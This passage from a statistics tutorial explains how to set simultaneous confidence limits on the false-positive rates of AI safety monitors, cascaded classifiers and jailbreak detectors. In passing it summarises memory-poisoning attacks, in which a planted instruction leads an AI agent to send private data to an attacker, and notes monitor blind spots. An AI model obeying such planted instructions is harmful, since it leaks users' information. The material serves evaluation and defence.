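
If the cells are independent, the evaluator can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. Zbyněk Šidák's adjustment gives each cell the allowance

$$\alpha' = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

Each limit is then correct with probability at least $1-\alpha'$, and all $m$ are correct with probability at least $(1-\alpha')^m = 1-\alpha$. For 20 cells and $\alpha = 5\%$, the allowance per cell is 0.256% with Šidák and 0.25% with Bonferroni. In the shared example, the upper limit for a cell with no false alarms is 0.595% with Šidák and 0.597% with Bonferroni.

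The four monitors share their prompts, however, so their counts may be related. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their limits tend to be wrong in the same audits, and fewer audits contain a wrong limit than Šidák's method allows for. The opposite can happen when monitors complement each other. Suppose a developer trained monitor A on the prompts that monitor B handles badly, so that prompts that set off one rarely set off the other. When A raises few alarms, B tends to raise more. Their limits are then wrong in different audits, and more audits contain a wrong limit than the multiplication gives.

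With Šidák's method, the joint error probability for 20 cells would be at most 5.12%, even if no two errors fell in the same audit. But the method lowers the limit by only 0.002 percentage points, which hardly justifies an assumption that the evaluator can't check. The evaluator could also validly add probabilities for the monitors that share prompts and multiply across the five independent kinds of traffic, but the limit would still be 0.595%.

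Bonferroni is therefore the safe default when monitors share prompts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that can run two detectors in parallel with Šidák's adjustment. The paper states that Bonferroni is the method for arbitrary dependence and that the paper has not established a condition under which Šidák's level is valid for these detectors. Its reported results use only one detector, so they need no adjustment.

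Bonferroni does not require independent tests, although some proofs assume them. *C-SafeGen* (2026), on guardrails that check a language model's claims during generation, justifies the $\alpha/m$ level by assuming independence and multiplying the tests' probabilities. The level is correct, but the union bound gives it without that assumption.

### What each additional cell costs

With no false alarms in $n$ prompts, the Bonferroni limit for one of $m$ cells is

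$$U = 1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(m/\alpha)}{n} = \frac{\ln m + \ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

The upper limit depends on the number of cells only through its logarithm. Doubling the number of cells adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the numerator, which raises the limit by 0.07 percentage points in a test with 1,000 prompts per cell.

| Cells in the family | Allowance per cell | Limit for 0 of 1,000 | Prompts per cell for a limit below 0.1%, with no alarms |
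|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.299% | 2,995 |
| 4 (one kind of traffic) | 1.25% | 0.437% | 4,380 |
| 5 (one monitor) | 1% | 0.459% | 4,603 |
| 20 (the whole table) | 0.25% | 0.597% | 5,989 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.757% | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.985% | 9,899 |

Going from one cell to 20 doubles the limit. Going from 20 to 1,000 raises it by another 65%.

When a cell has false alarms, the relative increase is smaller but the absolute increase is larger. With four alarms in 1,000 prompts, the limit rises from 0.91% to about 1.35% in a family of 20. To keep its limit below 1%, a cell in that family can have at most one alarm instead of four, since two alarms give about 1.01%.

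Planning around the minimum sample sizes in the last column is even riskier than it was for a single cell, because every cell has to be free of alarms. If all 20 true rates were 0.01%, a tenth of the ceiling, and an audit used 5,989 prompts per cell, about 11 cells would have no alarms on average, and the other nine would miss the target. With about 10,120 prompts per cell, each cell could have up to two alarms and still meet the target, and about 18 of the 20 would do so on average.

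### Splitting a fixed number of prompts

The figures above apply when the evaluator collects enough prompts for every new cell. If the total number of prompts is fixed, adding cells raises the upper limits much more. An evaluator who tests one monitor on 20,000 benign prompts from one kind of traffic and sees no alarms gets an upper limit of 0.015%. With 20 cells of 1,000 separate prompts each, and again no alarms, the simultaneous limit is 0.597%, about 40 times higher. The smaller samples account for a factor of 20, and the adjustment for a factor of two.

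Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, derives the general relationship for safety tests of robots and software agents. With $B$ trials divided equally among $m$ cells, each cell gets $B/m$ trials and an allowance of $\alpha/m$. When the reference failure rate is zero, the lowest rate that a clean test can rule out is approximately

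$$\frac{m \ln(m/\alpha)}{B}$$

The factor $m$ in front of the logarithm comes from splitting the trials. Singh also proves a lower bound for tests that may stop early. If every cell must meet the same requirements with its own observations, the expected total number of trials is at least $m$ times the theoretical minimum for one cell, so a more efficient stopping rule can't remove that factor.

Singh uses the formula to describe an attack. Someone who can add to the list of things to be tested could fill it with decoys, leaving fewer trials for the dangerous items. The result is only mathematical, because Singh did not run the planned robot experiment. An evaluator can create the same problem without an attacker by adding datasets that no decision depends on. With five important kinds of traffic and one monitor, 20,000 prompts give a limit of 0.115% for each kind. Adding 15 unimportant kinds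 raises all the limits to 0.597%.

Monitors can share prompts, so adding a monitor takes far fewer extra prompts than adding a kind of traffic. In the shared example, 20,000 prompts would provide 4,000 of each kind, and all four monitors could run on every prompt. With 20 simultaneous limits, the limit for any cell with no alarms would be 0.150%. Certifying a rate below 0.1% in all 20 cells would take at least 29,945 different prompts, or 119,780 if every cell needed its own. Sharing prompts makes the counts dependent, but the Bonferroni limits remain valid.

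### Unequal allowances

The parts of the allowance need not be equal, as long as they sum to α and the evaluator fixes them before seeing the counts. Suppose one of the 20 cells matters most because it represents the bulk of a product's traffic. The evaluator could give it 4% and divide the remaining 1% among the other 19. With no alarms, the important cell would have a limit of 0.321%, close to the unadjusted 0.299%, and the others would have 0.752% instead of the 0.597% they would have under an equal split. The other cells' limits rise only moderately because they depend on the logarithm of the allowance.

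A formula can also set the parts of α. *Beta-trees* (2023), a method for building histograms with confidence statements, repeatedly splits the data into smaller regions and sets each region's part by its depth in the splitting. Regions at the same depth get equal parts, and all the parts sum to α.

The guarantee would no longer hold if the evaluator saw the counts before choosing which cell gets the 4% error allowance. Giving it to whichever cell looks best effectively gives 4% to each of the 20 cells, so the union bound on the joint error probability rises to 80%.

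### Holm's tests and their awkward limits

Sture Holm's 1979 procedure can support more claims than Bonferroni with the same joint error allowance, and it doesn't assume independence. It tests yes-or-no claims, such as whether each of the 20 rates is below 0.7%. Suppose 16 cells have no false alarms in 1,000 prompts, three have one and the last has six. For each cell, the evaluator calculates a p-value, which is the probability of at most that many false alarms if the true rate were 0.7%. The p-value is 0.09% for a cell with no alarms and 0.72% for a cell with one.

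Bonferroni compares every p-value with 5%/20, or 0.25%, and certifies only the 16 clean cells. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Once it has certified the 16 clean cells, four remain and the threshold has risen to 5%/4, or 1.25%. The three cells with one alarm each now pass and the cell with six alarms fails, so Holm certifies 19 cells.

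Turning these decisions into upper limits is harder. An exact limit comes from testing every candidate rate in a cell at one fixed allowance. Under Holm's procedure, a cell's allowance depends on the counts in the other cells and on the chosen ceiling of 0.7%, so there is no fixed allowance for testing other rates. In 2008 Olivier Guilbaud, and separately Klaus Strassburger and Frank Bretz, derived simultaneous limits that agree with Holm's decisions. Here, all 19 certified cells would get a limit of exactly 0.7%. This is tighter than the Bonferroni limit of 0.82% for the three cells with one alarm, but looser than the Bonferroni limit of 0.597% for the 16 clean cells.

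Holm's procedure is a good choice if the evaluator only wants a list of cells that meet a ceiling fixed in advance. For a table of limits that readers can compare with their own ceilings, Bonferroni is simpler and gives more information about the clean cells.

### Methods that estimate the dependence

Bonferroni leaves part of the allowance unused when the errors overlap, so many researchers estimate the overlap from the data. Li and Ni (2026) do this in *Measured or Real?* for differences in accuracy between language models. On one benchmark, they compare 15 models in pairs under two prompt settings, which gives 210 differences. Their max-t method estimates how these differences vary together and finds one multiplier for all the intervals. Each interval extends from the estimated difference by this multiplier times the estimate's standard error.

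The multiplier is 3.51, whereas Bonferroni would require about 3.67, so the intervals are about 4% shorter. The joint coverage is approximate and improves with the number of test items. Li and Ni have 2,365 items per benchmark.

The method fails for a monitor that raises no alarms. The standard error in that cell is zero, so the interval has no width, as with the Wald limit. The cell's correlation with other cells is also undefined because its results do not vary. *Combining Stochastic Tendency and Distribution Overlap Towards Improved Nonparametric Effect Measures* (2023) uses the bootstrap to get shorter simultaneous intervals than Bonferroni gives, but bootstrap limits are also zero when the count is zero.

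Knowing how much the monitors agree would lower the limits only a little. If the evaluator knew that the four monitors always flag the same prompts, the table would have only five different cells, and the limit for a clean cell would fall from 0.597% to 0.459%. Real monitors agree less than that, so the reduction would be smaller.

### The dispute over whether to adjust

In 1990 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine adjustment for multiple comparisons. Adjustment reduces false findings but causes researchers to miss more real effects. He also objected to its premise that chance should be the first explanation for what researchers observe. In his view, scientists study a world with regular laws and should accept some wrong leads so that they do not miss important ones.

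His objection also applies to monitors. Suppose monitor B raises no alarms on 1,000 chemistry prompts, and the developer requires a rate below 0.5%. The cellwise limit of 0.299% meets the requirement. But if colleagues test 19 other cells in the same week, the simultaneous limit is 0.597%, which fails it, although neither the monitor nor its chemistry results have changed. It is also unclear which tests belong in the family, since the developer could just as well include last year's audits.

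Hemerik notes that failing to reject a hypothesis is in a sense not an error, because the researcher then makes no claim. The same is true of a limit that is higher than necessary, but such a limit can still lead a developer to discard a good monitor.

The best reply to Rothman is that the need for an adjustment depends on the statement being made. The psychologist Mark Rubin made this argument in 2021, distinguishing tests that each concern their own hypothesis from tests that jointly support a broader one. "Monitor B flags at most 0.3% of benign chemistry prompts" concerns one cell, and the cellwise limit supports it if the evaluator chose that cell in advance. "All 20 limits in this table are correct" concerns the whole family. Even if Rothman's objections to routine adjustment are reasonable, cellwise limits do not have 95% coverage for that statement. The family consists of the cells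 that the statement covers.

Sometimes a single calculated result depends on two limits both being correct. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) tests how much a synthetic network reveals about the real connections it was built from. It computes exact limits for a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates and combines them into one lower limit on the privacy loss. If either rate's limit is wrong, the privacy-loss limit may be wrong too, so the audit divides the error allowance between the two rates.

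The study of shift detection in safety classifiers uses both approaches. Its tests on 20 individual models are unadjusted because they only describe each model's behaviour, which fits Rubin's distinction. It applies Holm's procedure to eight highlighted comparisons, but these were chosen after the results were available, so the adjustment does not account for all the others that could have been highlighted.

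An evaluator who reports a table of monitors can publish the alarm counts with two columns of limits, one cellwise and one simultaneous, and let readers choose between them. A customer who only wants monitor B for chemistry questions can use the cellwise limit, and a regulator who wants to rely on the whole table can use the simultaneous limits.

With enough data, the adjustment may not affect the decision. Drew, Zinar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision*, describe how the security company CrowdStrike selects patterns that indicate an intruder exploring a network. For each pattern, they test whether every customer would average fewer than one false alarm per day. They divide a 5% allowance among the customers and keep the pattern only if all the tests succeed. They kept the same 54 patterns when they varied the total allowance from 0.1%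 to 20%.

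## A requirement that every cell pass: when no adjustment is needed

Some language models answer questions about sound recordings, and developers may compress the recordings first to save memory and time. Compression that barely lowers overall accuracy can still ruin the answers to one type of question. In *Task-Aware Answer Preservation Under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, Ivry (2026) therefore approves a compression setting only if it adds at most five percentage points of error for every type of question, such as those about speech, music or the timing of events.

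Each question type is a cell with its own upper limit. The model answers every question twice, once from the original recording and once from the compressed one. If compression turns $n_+$ right answers wrong and $n_-$ wrong answers right among $n$ recordings, the observed increase in error is $(n_+ - n_-)/n$. Its upper limit is

$$U = u_t(n_+, n) - l_t(n_-, n)$$

where $u_t$ and $l_t$ are the exact upper and lower limits for a single rate, each with error allowance $t$. In one test, a setting that kept about 80% of each recording turned 218 of 1,991 speech answers wrong and 47 right. The observed increase was 8.59 points, with an upper limit of 11.11.

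Ivry makes three claims about each combination of model, dataset and compressor, and gives each claim a third of a 5% allowance. One claim is that a chosen setting meets the tolerance for every question type. Ivry does not divide that claim's 1.67% among the question types, however many there are.

A setting should not be approved if at least one question type loses more than five points. For any one such type, Ivry can approve the setting only if the type's upper limit is at most five points, which is below its true loss. That limit is too low with probability at most 1.67%, so the probability of a wrong approval is also at most 1.67%. The other question types can only block the approval.

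Ivry notes that this makes the decision valid but does not give joint coverage of all the intervals shown, because the limit for each question type still has its own chance of being wrong.

### Why each test can use the full allowance

The argument works for any monitors and any kinds of traffic. Suppose the evaluator fixes a ceiling $c_j$ for each cell and certifies the table only if $U_j \le c_j$ in every cell. If the certificate would be false, some cell $i$ has a true rate above its ceiling, and

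$$P(\text{certify}) \le P(U_i \le c_i) \le P(U_i < p_i) \le \alpha$$

The evaluator doesn't know which cell this is, but the true rates determine it before anyone draws a prompt. The proof needs no assumption about dependence, and each cell can have its own ceiling.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) credits it to work by Gleser in 1973 and Berger in 1982. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives the example of upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of the measurements are continuous and some are counts, and many are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to build. The buyer can instead test each property at the full α and accept the fabric only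 if it passes all nine tests.

Requiring all 20 cells to pass does not allow a larger α for each test, because α has to hold in the worst case. Berger shows that the worst case is a product with one property just below standard and all the others excellent. In the shared example, that means one cell with a rate just above 0.3% and 19 with a rate of zero. All 20 cells then pass a 0.3% ceiling in almost 5% of audits. If all 20 rates were just above 0.3% and the counts were independent, the chance that every cell would pass would be practically zero.

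Drug regulators apply the same principle. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a 2022 guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes migraine trials in which a drug has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. These co-primary endpoints need no adjustment because the trial succeeds only if the drug meets both. The FDA rejects suggestions to test each endpoint at a significance level of 6% or 7% instead of 5% to make up for the extra difficulty. A burn treatment trial that can succeed by showing either faster wound closure or less scarring does need an adjustment, because it has two chances of a false success.

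Two audits described earlier split their error allowance across tests, although their pass rules did not require it. CrowdStrike keeps a detection pattern only if the tests for all customers succeed, so each test of a given pattern could have used the full 5%. Yang and Wang's defect-inspection system must meet both of its targets to pass, so each limit could have used the full 10%. The chance of wrongly passing a single system fixed in advance would still have been at most 10%. The two failed runs would have failed even with the larger allowance.

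If one cell fails, the evaluator has no certificate for the others. When 19 of 20 cells pass, the evaluator cannot certify just those 19 at the same confidence, because the counts determined which cells were kept. Holm's procedure can certify part of a table, but it starts from the divided allowance. Ivry imposes a similar restriction. A question type without data blocks approval of a compressed setting, and a revised setting needs fresh test data.

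### A limit for the worst cell

A certificate answers yes or no for ceilings chosen in advance. The same reasoning also produces a number. Let $M$ be the largest of the cellwise limits, and let $i$ be the cell with the highest true rate. Since $M$ is at least as large as $U_i$,

$$P(M < p_{\max}) \le P(U_i < p_i) \le \alpha$$

The largest cellwise limit, $M$, is therefore a valid 95% upper limit on the largest true rate, whatever the dependence between cells. No cell's rate exceeds the largest, so $M$ is also a 95% upper limit on all the cells' rates simultaneously.

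In Ivry's audit, EnCodec, a neural audio codec, did not qualify at 3 kilobits per second because the upper limits were 5.49 points for music and 6.91 for sound events. The larger limit still holds for all four question types in that test, at 98.3% confidence. A developer who could accept seven extra points of error would therefore have the evidence needed to use this setting, provided they did not choose that tolerance to fit the result.

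In run 211 of the defect-inspection system, dividing the 10% allowance between the two error rates gave limits of 13.5% for evidence loss and 11.3% for excess activation. Without the division, the larger limit is 12.5%, and it applies to both rates. This common limit is tighter for evidence loss but looser for excess activation.

When cells differ in size, the cell with the highest observed rate may not have the largest limit. One false alarm in 100 prompts gives an observed rate of 1% and a limit of 4.66%. Fifteen in 1,000 gives a higher observed rate, 1.5%, but a lower limit, 2.30%. An evaluator who picked the cell with the highest observed rate would report 2.30% for the table instead of the correct 4.66%.

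### Giving every cell the highest count

A common limit is crude when one cell is much smaller than the others, because the small cell raises the figure for all of them. The evaluator can instead find the highest number of false alarms in any cell, $K_{\max}$, and use it with each cell's own sample size:

$$V_j = U(K_{\max},\, n_j)$$

Here $U(k, n)$ is the exact upper limit for $k$ alarms in $n$ prompts, and it is 100% if $k$ is at least $n$. The limits $V_j$ all hold together with 95% confidence, even though each is computed with the full 5% error allowance.

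The proof is elementary. For each cell, let $k_j$ be the largest count that would put the exact limit below the true rate $p_j$, or −1 if no count would. This number depends only on $p_j$ and $n_j$. The limit $V_j$ is wrong exactly when $K_{\max} \le k_j$, so the table contains a wrong limit exactly when $K_{\max}$ is at most the largest of the $k_j$. Let $i$ be the cell with that largest value. Its own count $K_i$ is never above $K_{\max}$, and therefore

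$$P(\text{at least one } V_j < p_j) = P(K_{\max} \le k_i) \le P(K_i \le k_i) < \alpha$$

If every $k_j$ is −1, no limit can be wrong.

The argument holds in an example with two cells of different sizes. Suppose one cell has 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.3%, and the other has 3,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.16%. The first limit is wrong only if neither cell has an alarm. The second is wrong if neither cell has more than one alarm, which includes the first case. The larger cell has at most one alarm in 4.8% of audits, so the joint error probability cannot exceed 4.8%. If the two counts are independent, the joint error probability is about 0.95%.

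If all the cells have the same size, as in the shared example, $V_j$ equals the largest cellwise limit. With unequal sizes, neither rule is always better. The highest-count rule keeps each cell's own sample size, which usually gives large cells lower limits but can give a small cell a much higher one. If a cell of 10,000 prompts has five alarms and a cell of 100 has none, the highest-count rule gives them limits of about 0.11% and 10%, while the largest cellwise limit is 2.95% for both. The evaluator has to choose a rule before seeing the counts.

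### Eight cells without an event

The rule is most useful when every count is zero, since each cell then keeps its ordinary cellwise limit. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) contains a table with all zero counts. It covers attacks on AI agents that store notes in a memory. An attacker plants an instruction in the memory, and the agent later reads it and sends the attacker private information. Leong's detector checks the agent's log for a memory read before the outgoing message.

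In eight test cells, all 289 successful attacks left this trace. To calculate the limits on the rate of missing traces, Leong uses the number of attack scenarios as the sample size, because repeated trials of one scenario tend to give the same result. Each cell has between 7 and 33 scenarios. The table compares Leong's published limits, which are the upper ends of two-sided 95% Wilson intervals, with two sets of exact simultaneous limits. The table treats the scenarios in each cell as independent draws.

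| Scenarios in the cell | Wilson, each cell separately | Highest-count rule | Bonferroni for 8 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10.4% | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| 28 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| 14 (three cells) | 21.5% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| 13 | 22.8% | 20.6% | 32.3% |
| 12 | 24.3% | 22.1% | 34.5% |
| 7 | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.6% |

Several cells share models and scenarios, but the highest-count limits allow for any dependence between cells. These limits are one-sided, which makes them lower than the Wilson limits.

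Leong had preregistered a target of 10% and reports that no registered cell met it. The 8.7% in the table does not change this, because anyone who switches methods now already knows that every count is zero. Pooling two of the cells would cover 35 different scenarios and give a Wilson limit of 9.9%, but Leong does not count this as meeting the target, which was registered for each cell separately.

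The detector's false alarms are a much bigger problem than its missing traces. Harmless agents also read their memory before sending messages, and in 4,160 benign trials with 13 models, Leong found false-positive rates from 24.7% to 57.6%. A claim that every cell passes depends on the worst cell, whose upper limit would be above 57.6%, which is unacceptable with or without adjustment. Leong estimates that if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real, and concludes that the detector should not be deployed on its own.

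### Choosing between the highest count and Bonferroni

If all 20 cells of the shared example have no false alarms, the highest-count rule gives every cell a limit of 0.299%, compared with 0.597% under Bonferroni. Both sets of limits hold for all 20 cells at once. But if one cell has five false alarms and the other 19 have none, the highest-count rule raises all 20 limits to 1.05%.

| Highest count in the table | Limit for every cell, highest-count rule | Bonferroni limit for the worst cell | Bonferroni limit for a clean cell |
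|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.82% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.01% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 1.18% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.51% | 0.60% |

The highest-count rule always gives the tighter upper limit for the worst cell, so it is the better choice for a statement such as "No monitor flags more than 1% of any of the five kinds of benign traffic". It allows each cell up to four alarms instead of one.

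Bonferroni is better when readers want to compare cells or pick out the good ones. Once any cell has two alarms, the cells with none have lower limits under Bonferroni than under the highest-count rule. When sample sizes are equal, the highest-count rule also hides differences, because a monitor with no alarms gets the same limit as the worst monitor. If the evaluator expects one kind of traffic to be much harder than the rest, such as chemistry questions that resemble requests for weapons, Bonferroni keeps the alarms in that cell from raising the limits for the others.

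An evaluator who doesn't know what to expect can split the 5% error allowance equally between the two rules. The highest-count limits then use 2.5%, the Bonferroni limits use 0.125% per cell, and every cell gets the lower of its two limits. By the union bound, all 20 limits are correct with probability at least 95%. If the table is completely clean, each limit is 0.368%. If one cell has five alarms and the others have none, that cell gets 1.16% and the clean cells get 0.67%. Calculating both sets at the full 5% and publishing whichever looks better is not valid, because the joint error probability could be as high as 10%.

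### The chance that every cell passes

The highest-count rule does not divide α, but each additional cell is another chance for a high count, so a good set of monitors becomes less likely to pass. The table shows the probability that every cell meets a 1% ceiling, assuming 1,000 prompts per cell and independent counts.

| Cells | All true rates 0.1% | All true rates 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 94.8% |
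| 5 | 98.2% | 76.4% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 0.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, every monitor is at a fifth of the ceiling, yet a table of 20 cells fails two times out of three. Dependence between cells can make a pass more likely. If the four monitors in the shared example always flagged the same prompts, there would be only five different counts, and the table would pass 76% of the time.

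Bonferroni limits make passing much harder. If 20 independent cells each have a true rate of 0.1%, all of them would meet the 1% ceiling in 0.2% of audits with Bonferroni limits, compared with 93% when each cell uses the full allowance.

The straightforward remedy is to test more prompts. With 1,500 per cell instead of 1,000, each cell can have up to eight false alarms and still pass. If 20 cells each had a true rate of 0.2%, there would be a 93% chance that all of them pass. For drug trials, the FDA similarly suggests planning for about a 90% chance of success on each endpoint, because two independent endpoints with an 80% chance each will both succeed only 64% of the time.

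A cell can be too small to pass whatever its results. In Ivry's audit, a question type needs at least 94 recordings for its upper limit to fall to the five-point tolerance, even if compression changes no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One of the datasets has 3,812 test recordings divided among 47 question types, or about 81 per type. Emotion recognition had only 88, so it could not have passed. A Bonferroni adjustment for 47 types would have raised the minimum to 169. Ivry found no compressed setting that passed for every question type, but some types had too few recordings to pass under any setting.

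Saikali and Berger warn that intersection-union tests often have poor power, and they construct a test for two independent measurements that passes more often with the same data. At α = 5%, it accepts a product if both p-values are at most 5%, as usual, but also if both are between 5% and 10%, both are between 10% and 15%, and so on up to 50%. The error probability is still at most 5%.

The extra acceptances mean that a better measurement can turn a pass into a failure. P-values of 7% and 8% pass, but 1% and 8% fail, so a developer could lose a certificate because one monitor raised fewer false alarms. The construction also requires independent measurements, which monitors tested on the same prompts do not provide. The ordinary rule is the most powerful of the tests in which better data can never turn a pass into a failure, under conditions that Berger takes from a 1952 result by Erich Lehmann.

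## One rate for a whole system: combined monitors and average traffic

A diffusion language model starts its answer as a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors this process with three signals. The first compares the model's probabilities for refusal words, such as "sorry", and compliance words, such as "sure", before the model fills any blanks. The second measures how fast the model's predictions drift from their starting point. The third measures how fast the balance moves from refusal towards compliance. The detector raises an alarm if any one signal crosses its threshold.

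The detector uses three signals because each one misses some attacks. On the model Dream-7B, each signal had at least one type of attack of which it caught no more than 26%, while the three together caught at least 78% of every type. But combining them also raises the false-positive rate. Bach and colleagues set each signal's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 450 benign prompts, and the whole detector flagged about 14% of the same prompts.

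Someone whose harmless prompt is flagged is unlikely to care which monitor flagged it. The combined false-positive rate, the probability that at least one monitor flags a benign item, matters to that person. Limits on the monitors' separate rates do not give this probability directly.

### From separate rates to a combined rate

Let $p_i$ be the FPR of monitor $i$ on one kind of traffic, and let $p_{\text{any}}$ be the combined rate. Every prompt that sets off the worst monitor also counts as a combined alarm, so $p_{\text{any}}$ is at least as high as the largest $p_i$. Adding the rates counts each flagged prompt at least once, and more than once if several monitors flag it. Therefore

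$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; p_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

The lower end applies when the prompts that set off the other monitors all set off the worst one too. The upper end applies when no prompt sets off two monitors. If the monitors flag prompts independently, the combined rate is

$$p_{\text{any}} = 1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

Three signals that each have a 5% false-positive rate could have a combined rate anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the rate would be 14.3% if they were independent. The observed 14% suggests that the signals rarely raise false alarms on the same prompts.

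When monitors have low false-positive rates, their combined rate if they are independent is close to the worst case, in which they never flag the same benign prompt. Four monitors that each flag 0.2% of benign programming prompts have a combined rate of 0.798% if they are independent and 0.8% in the worst case. Only strong overlap would lower the combined rate much, to as little as 0.2%. Developers often look for monitors that make different mistakes because these catch more attacks together, but such monitors may also add more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, but they measured this on attempted attacks, and the overlap on benign prompts could be different.

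To hold the combined rate at 5%, Bach and colleagues give each of the three signals a third of it and rely on the upper bound. A third of 5% is 7.5 of the 450 prompts. They report a combined rate of 5.1%, or 23 prompts, slightly above the intended limit. If they measured this rate on the same prompts they used to set the thresholds, as their description suggests, at least one signal must have flagged at least eight prompts, because three signals flagging seven each could flag no more than 21. Rounding 7.5 up to eight would explain the excess.

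In a wider test with 16 combinations of answer length and block size, the combined rate ranged from 9% to 12%, against a target of 10%. The combined rate can't exceed the sum of the three signals' rates, so if it is 12%, at least one signal must flag 4% or more, above its share of 3.33%. This bound guarantees the target only if each signal's true rate is within its share, and setting thresholds on a few hundred prompts does not ensure that. Even if the 23 alarms had come from 450 fresh prompts, the exact upper limit on the combined rate would be about 7.2%.

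The stricter thresholds also reduced detection. On Dream-7B, the third signal alone caught 94% of one type of attack when allowed to flag 5% of benign prompts. Detection fell to 85% when the whole detector was held to about 5%.

Bach and colleagues therefore tried a rule that puts the three signals on a common scale, takes the largest value and sets one threshold for it. This controls the combined false-positive rate directly and uses the full allowance. In the four settings they tested, the new rule raised detection by at most 2.5 percentage points. The gain was small because the signals rarely flag the same benign prompts, so the union bound was already close to the actual combined rate. A trained combination of the same signals raised detection from 29% to 57% in one setting, although it did worse than the simple rule in another. These results suggest that the union bound is not the main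 cause of the detector's weak results at fixed thresholds, although Bach and colleagues conclude that it is.

### When a second classifier has to agree

A cascade works the other way round. A cheap first classifier screens everything, and an alarm there only sends the item to a more expensive second classifier. If the system refuses an item only when both classifiers raise an alarm, its FPR is at most the smaller of the two rates:

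$$p_{\text{both}} \le \min(p_1, p_2)$$

If the two classifiers were independent, both would flag a benign prompt at a rate of $p_1 \times p_2$, but benign prompts that one flags are likely to be flagged by the other. Multiplying the rates may therefore greatly underestimate the number of false alarms.

The production system of Cunningham and colleagues is close to this design. An activation probe monitors every exchange with the model and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a trial between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the system's refusal rate was 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of the queries the probe escalated.

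The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The system refuses only exchanges that the probe has escalated, so the share of benign traffic escalated is an upper bound on the system's FPR. A very high probe score can lead to a refusal even if the second classifier alone would have let the exchange pass, so the second classifier's own FPR is not an upper bound, although it would be if both had to raise an alarm.

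Cunningham and colleagues do not give the number of queries behind the 0.05%, so readers cannot calculate a confidence limit for it. Five refusals in 10,000 queries would give a limit of 0.105%, while 5,000 in ten million would give 0.051%. A month of production traffic is probably closer to the second case, but the difference matters when comparing systems. They compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the previous generation, but their own version of that earlier design refused 0.073% of production queries, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The systems guarded different models, so some of these differences may come from the traffic.

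To audit a cascade, an evaluator can send benign prompts through the whole system and count the refusals at the end. Suppose the first classifier escalates 55 of 1,000 benign prompts to the second, and the system refuses none of the 1,000. The limit on the system's FPR is 0.299%, because all 1,000 prompts count as trials. The limit on the refusal rate among escalated prompts is higher, at 5.3%, because it is based on only 55 trials.

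### Adding limits and adding counts

A customer who switches on all four monitors in the shared example may have only a table of cellwise limits. If no monitor raised an alarm on 1,000 programming prompts, each monitor's limit is 0.299%. The obvious way to combine the four limits is to add them, which gives 1.20%.

This sum has a lower guaranteed confidence than each of its parts. If all four limits are correct, their sum is at least the sum of the true rates, and so at least the combined rate. By the union bound, all four are correct in at least 80% of audits. In general, the sum of $m$ limits, each with an error allowance of α, is guaranteed only at a confidence of $1-m\alpha$.

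The coverage of the separate limits alone cannot guarantee more than that. For example, four procedures could each report the true rate in 95% of audits and zero in the other 5%, with no two failing in the same audit. Each would have 95% coverage, but the sum of their limits would be too low in 20% of audits.

Exact limits behave much better than these imaginary ones, because a correct limit usually lies well above the true rate and makes up for one that is too low. Under the normal approximation, each limit is the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors, so the sum of the four limits is the sum of the observed rates plus 1.645 times the sum of their standard errors. The standard error of the summed rates is smaller than the sum of the standard errors, unless the errors move together perfectly and the two are equal. The sum of the limits is therefore usually higher than it needs to be, and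 its coverage is at least 95%.

The exact limits show the same pattern in a simple case. If all four true rates were just above 0.299%, the sum of the limits would be too low only when no monitor raised an alarm. This happens in 5% of audits if the monitors always flag the same prompts, and in about six audits in a million if their counts are independent. The plain sum has not been proven to hold at 95% in general, because the normal approximation is unreliable for rare alarms, but there is no reason to think that it usually fails, and its main fault is that it is higher than necessary.

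When all the monitors have run on the same prompts, the evaluator can get a much tighter limit by counting the prompts that at least one monitor flagged and computing one exact limit from that count. Each prompt either sets off the system or does not, so the count is binomial with $n = 1{,}000$, and the limit needs no adjustment for the number of monitors. The count also reflects how much the monitors' flags actually overlap.

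The table compares the methods for two audits. In one, no monitor raised an alarm. In the other, the four monitors raised two, one, one and zero alarms, all on different prompts.

| Method | Guaranteed confidence | No alarms | Four prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact limit for prompts flagged by any monitor | 95% | 0.299% | 0.91% |
| Sum of the four cellwise limits | 80% | 1.20% | 1.87% |
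| Four times the largest cellwise limit | 95% | 1.20% | 2.51% |
| Sum of the four Bonferroni limits | 95% | 1.75% | 2.52% |

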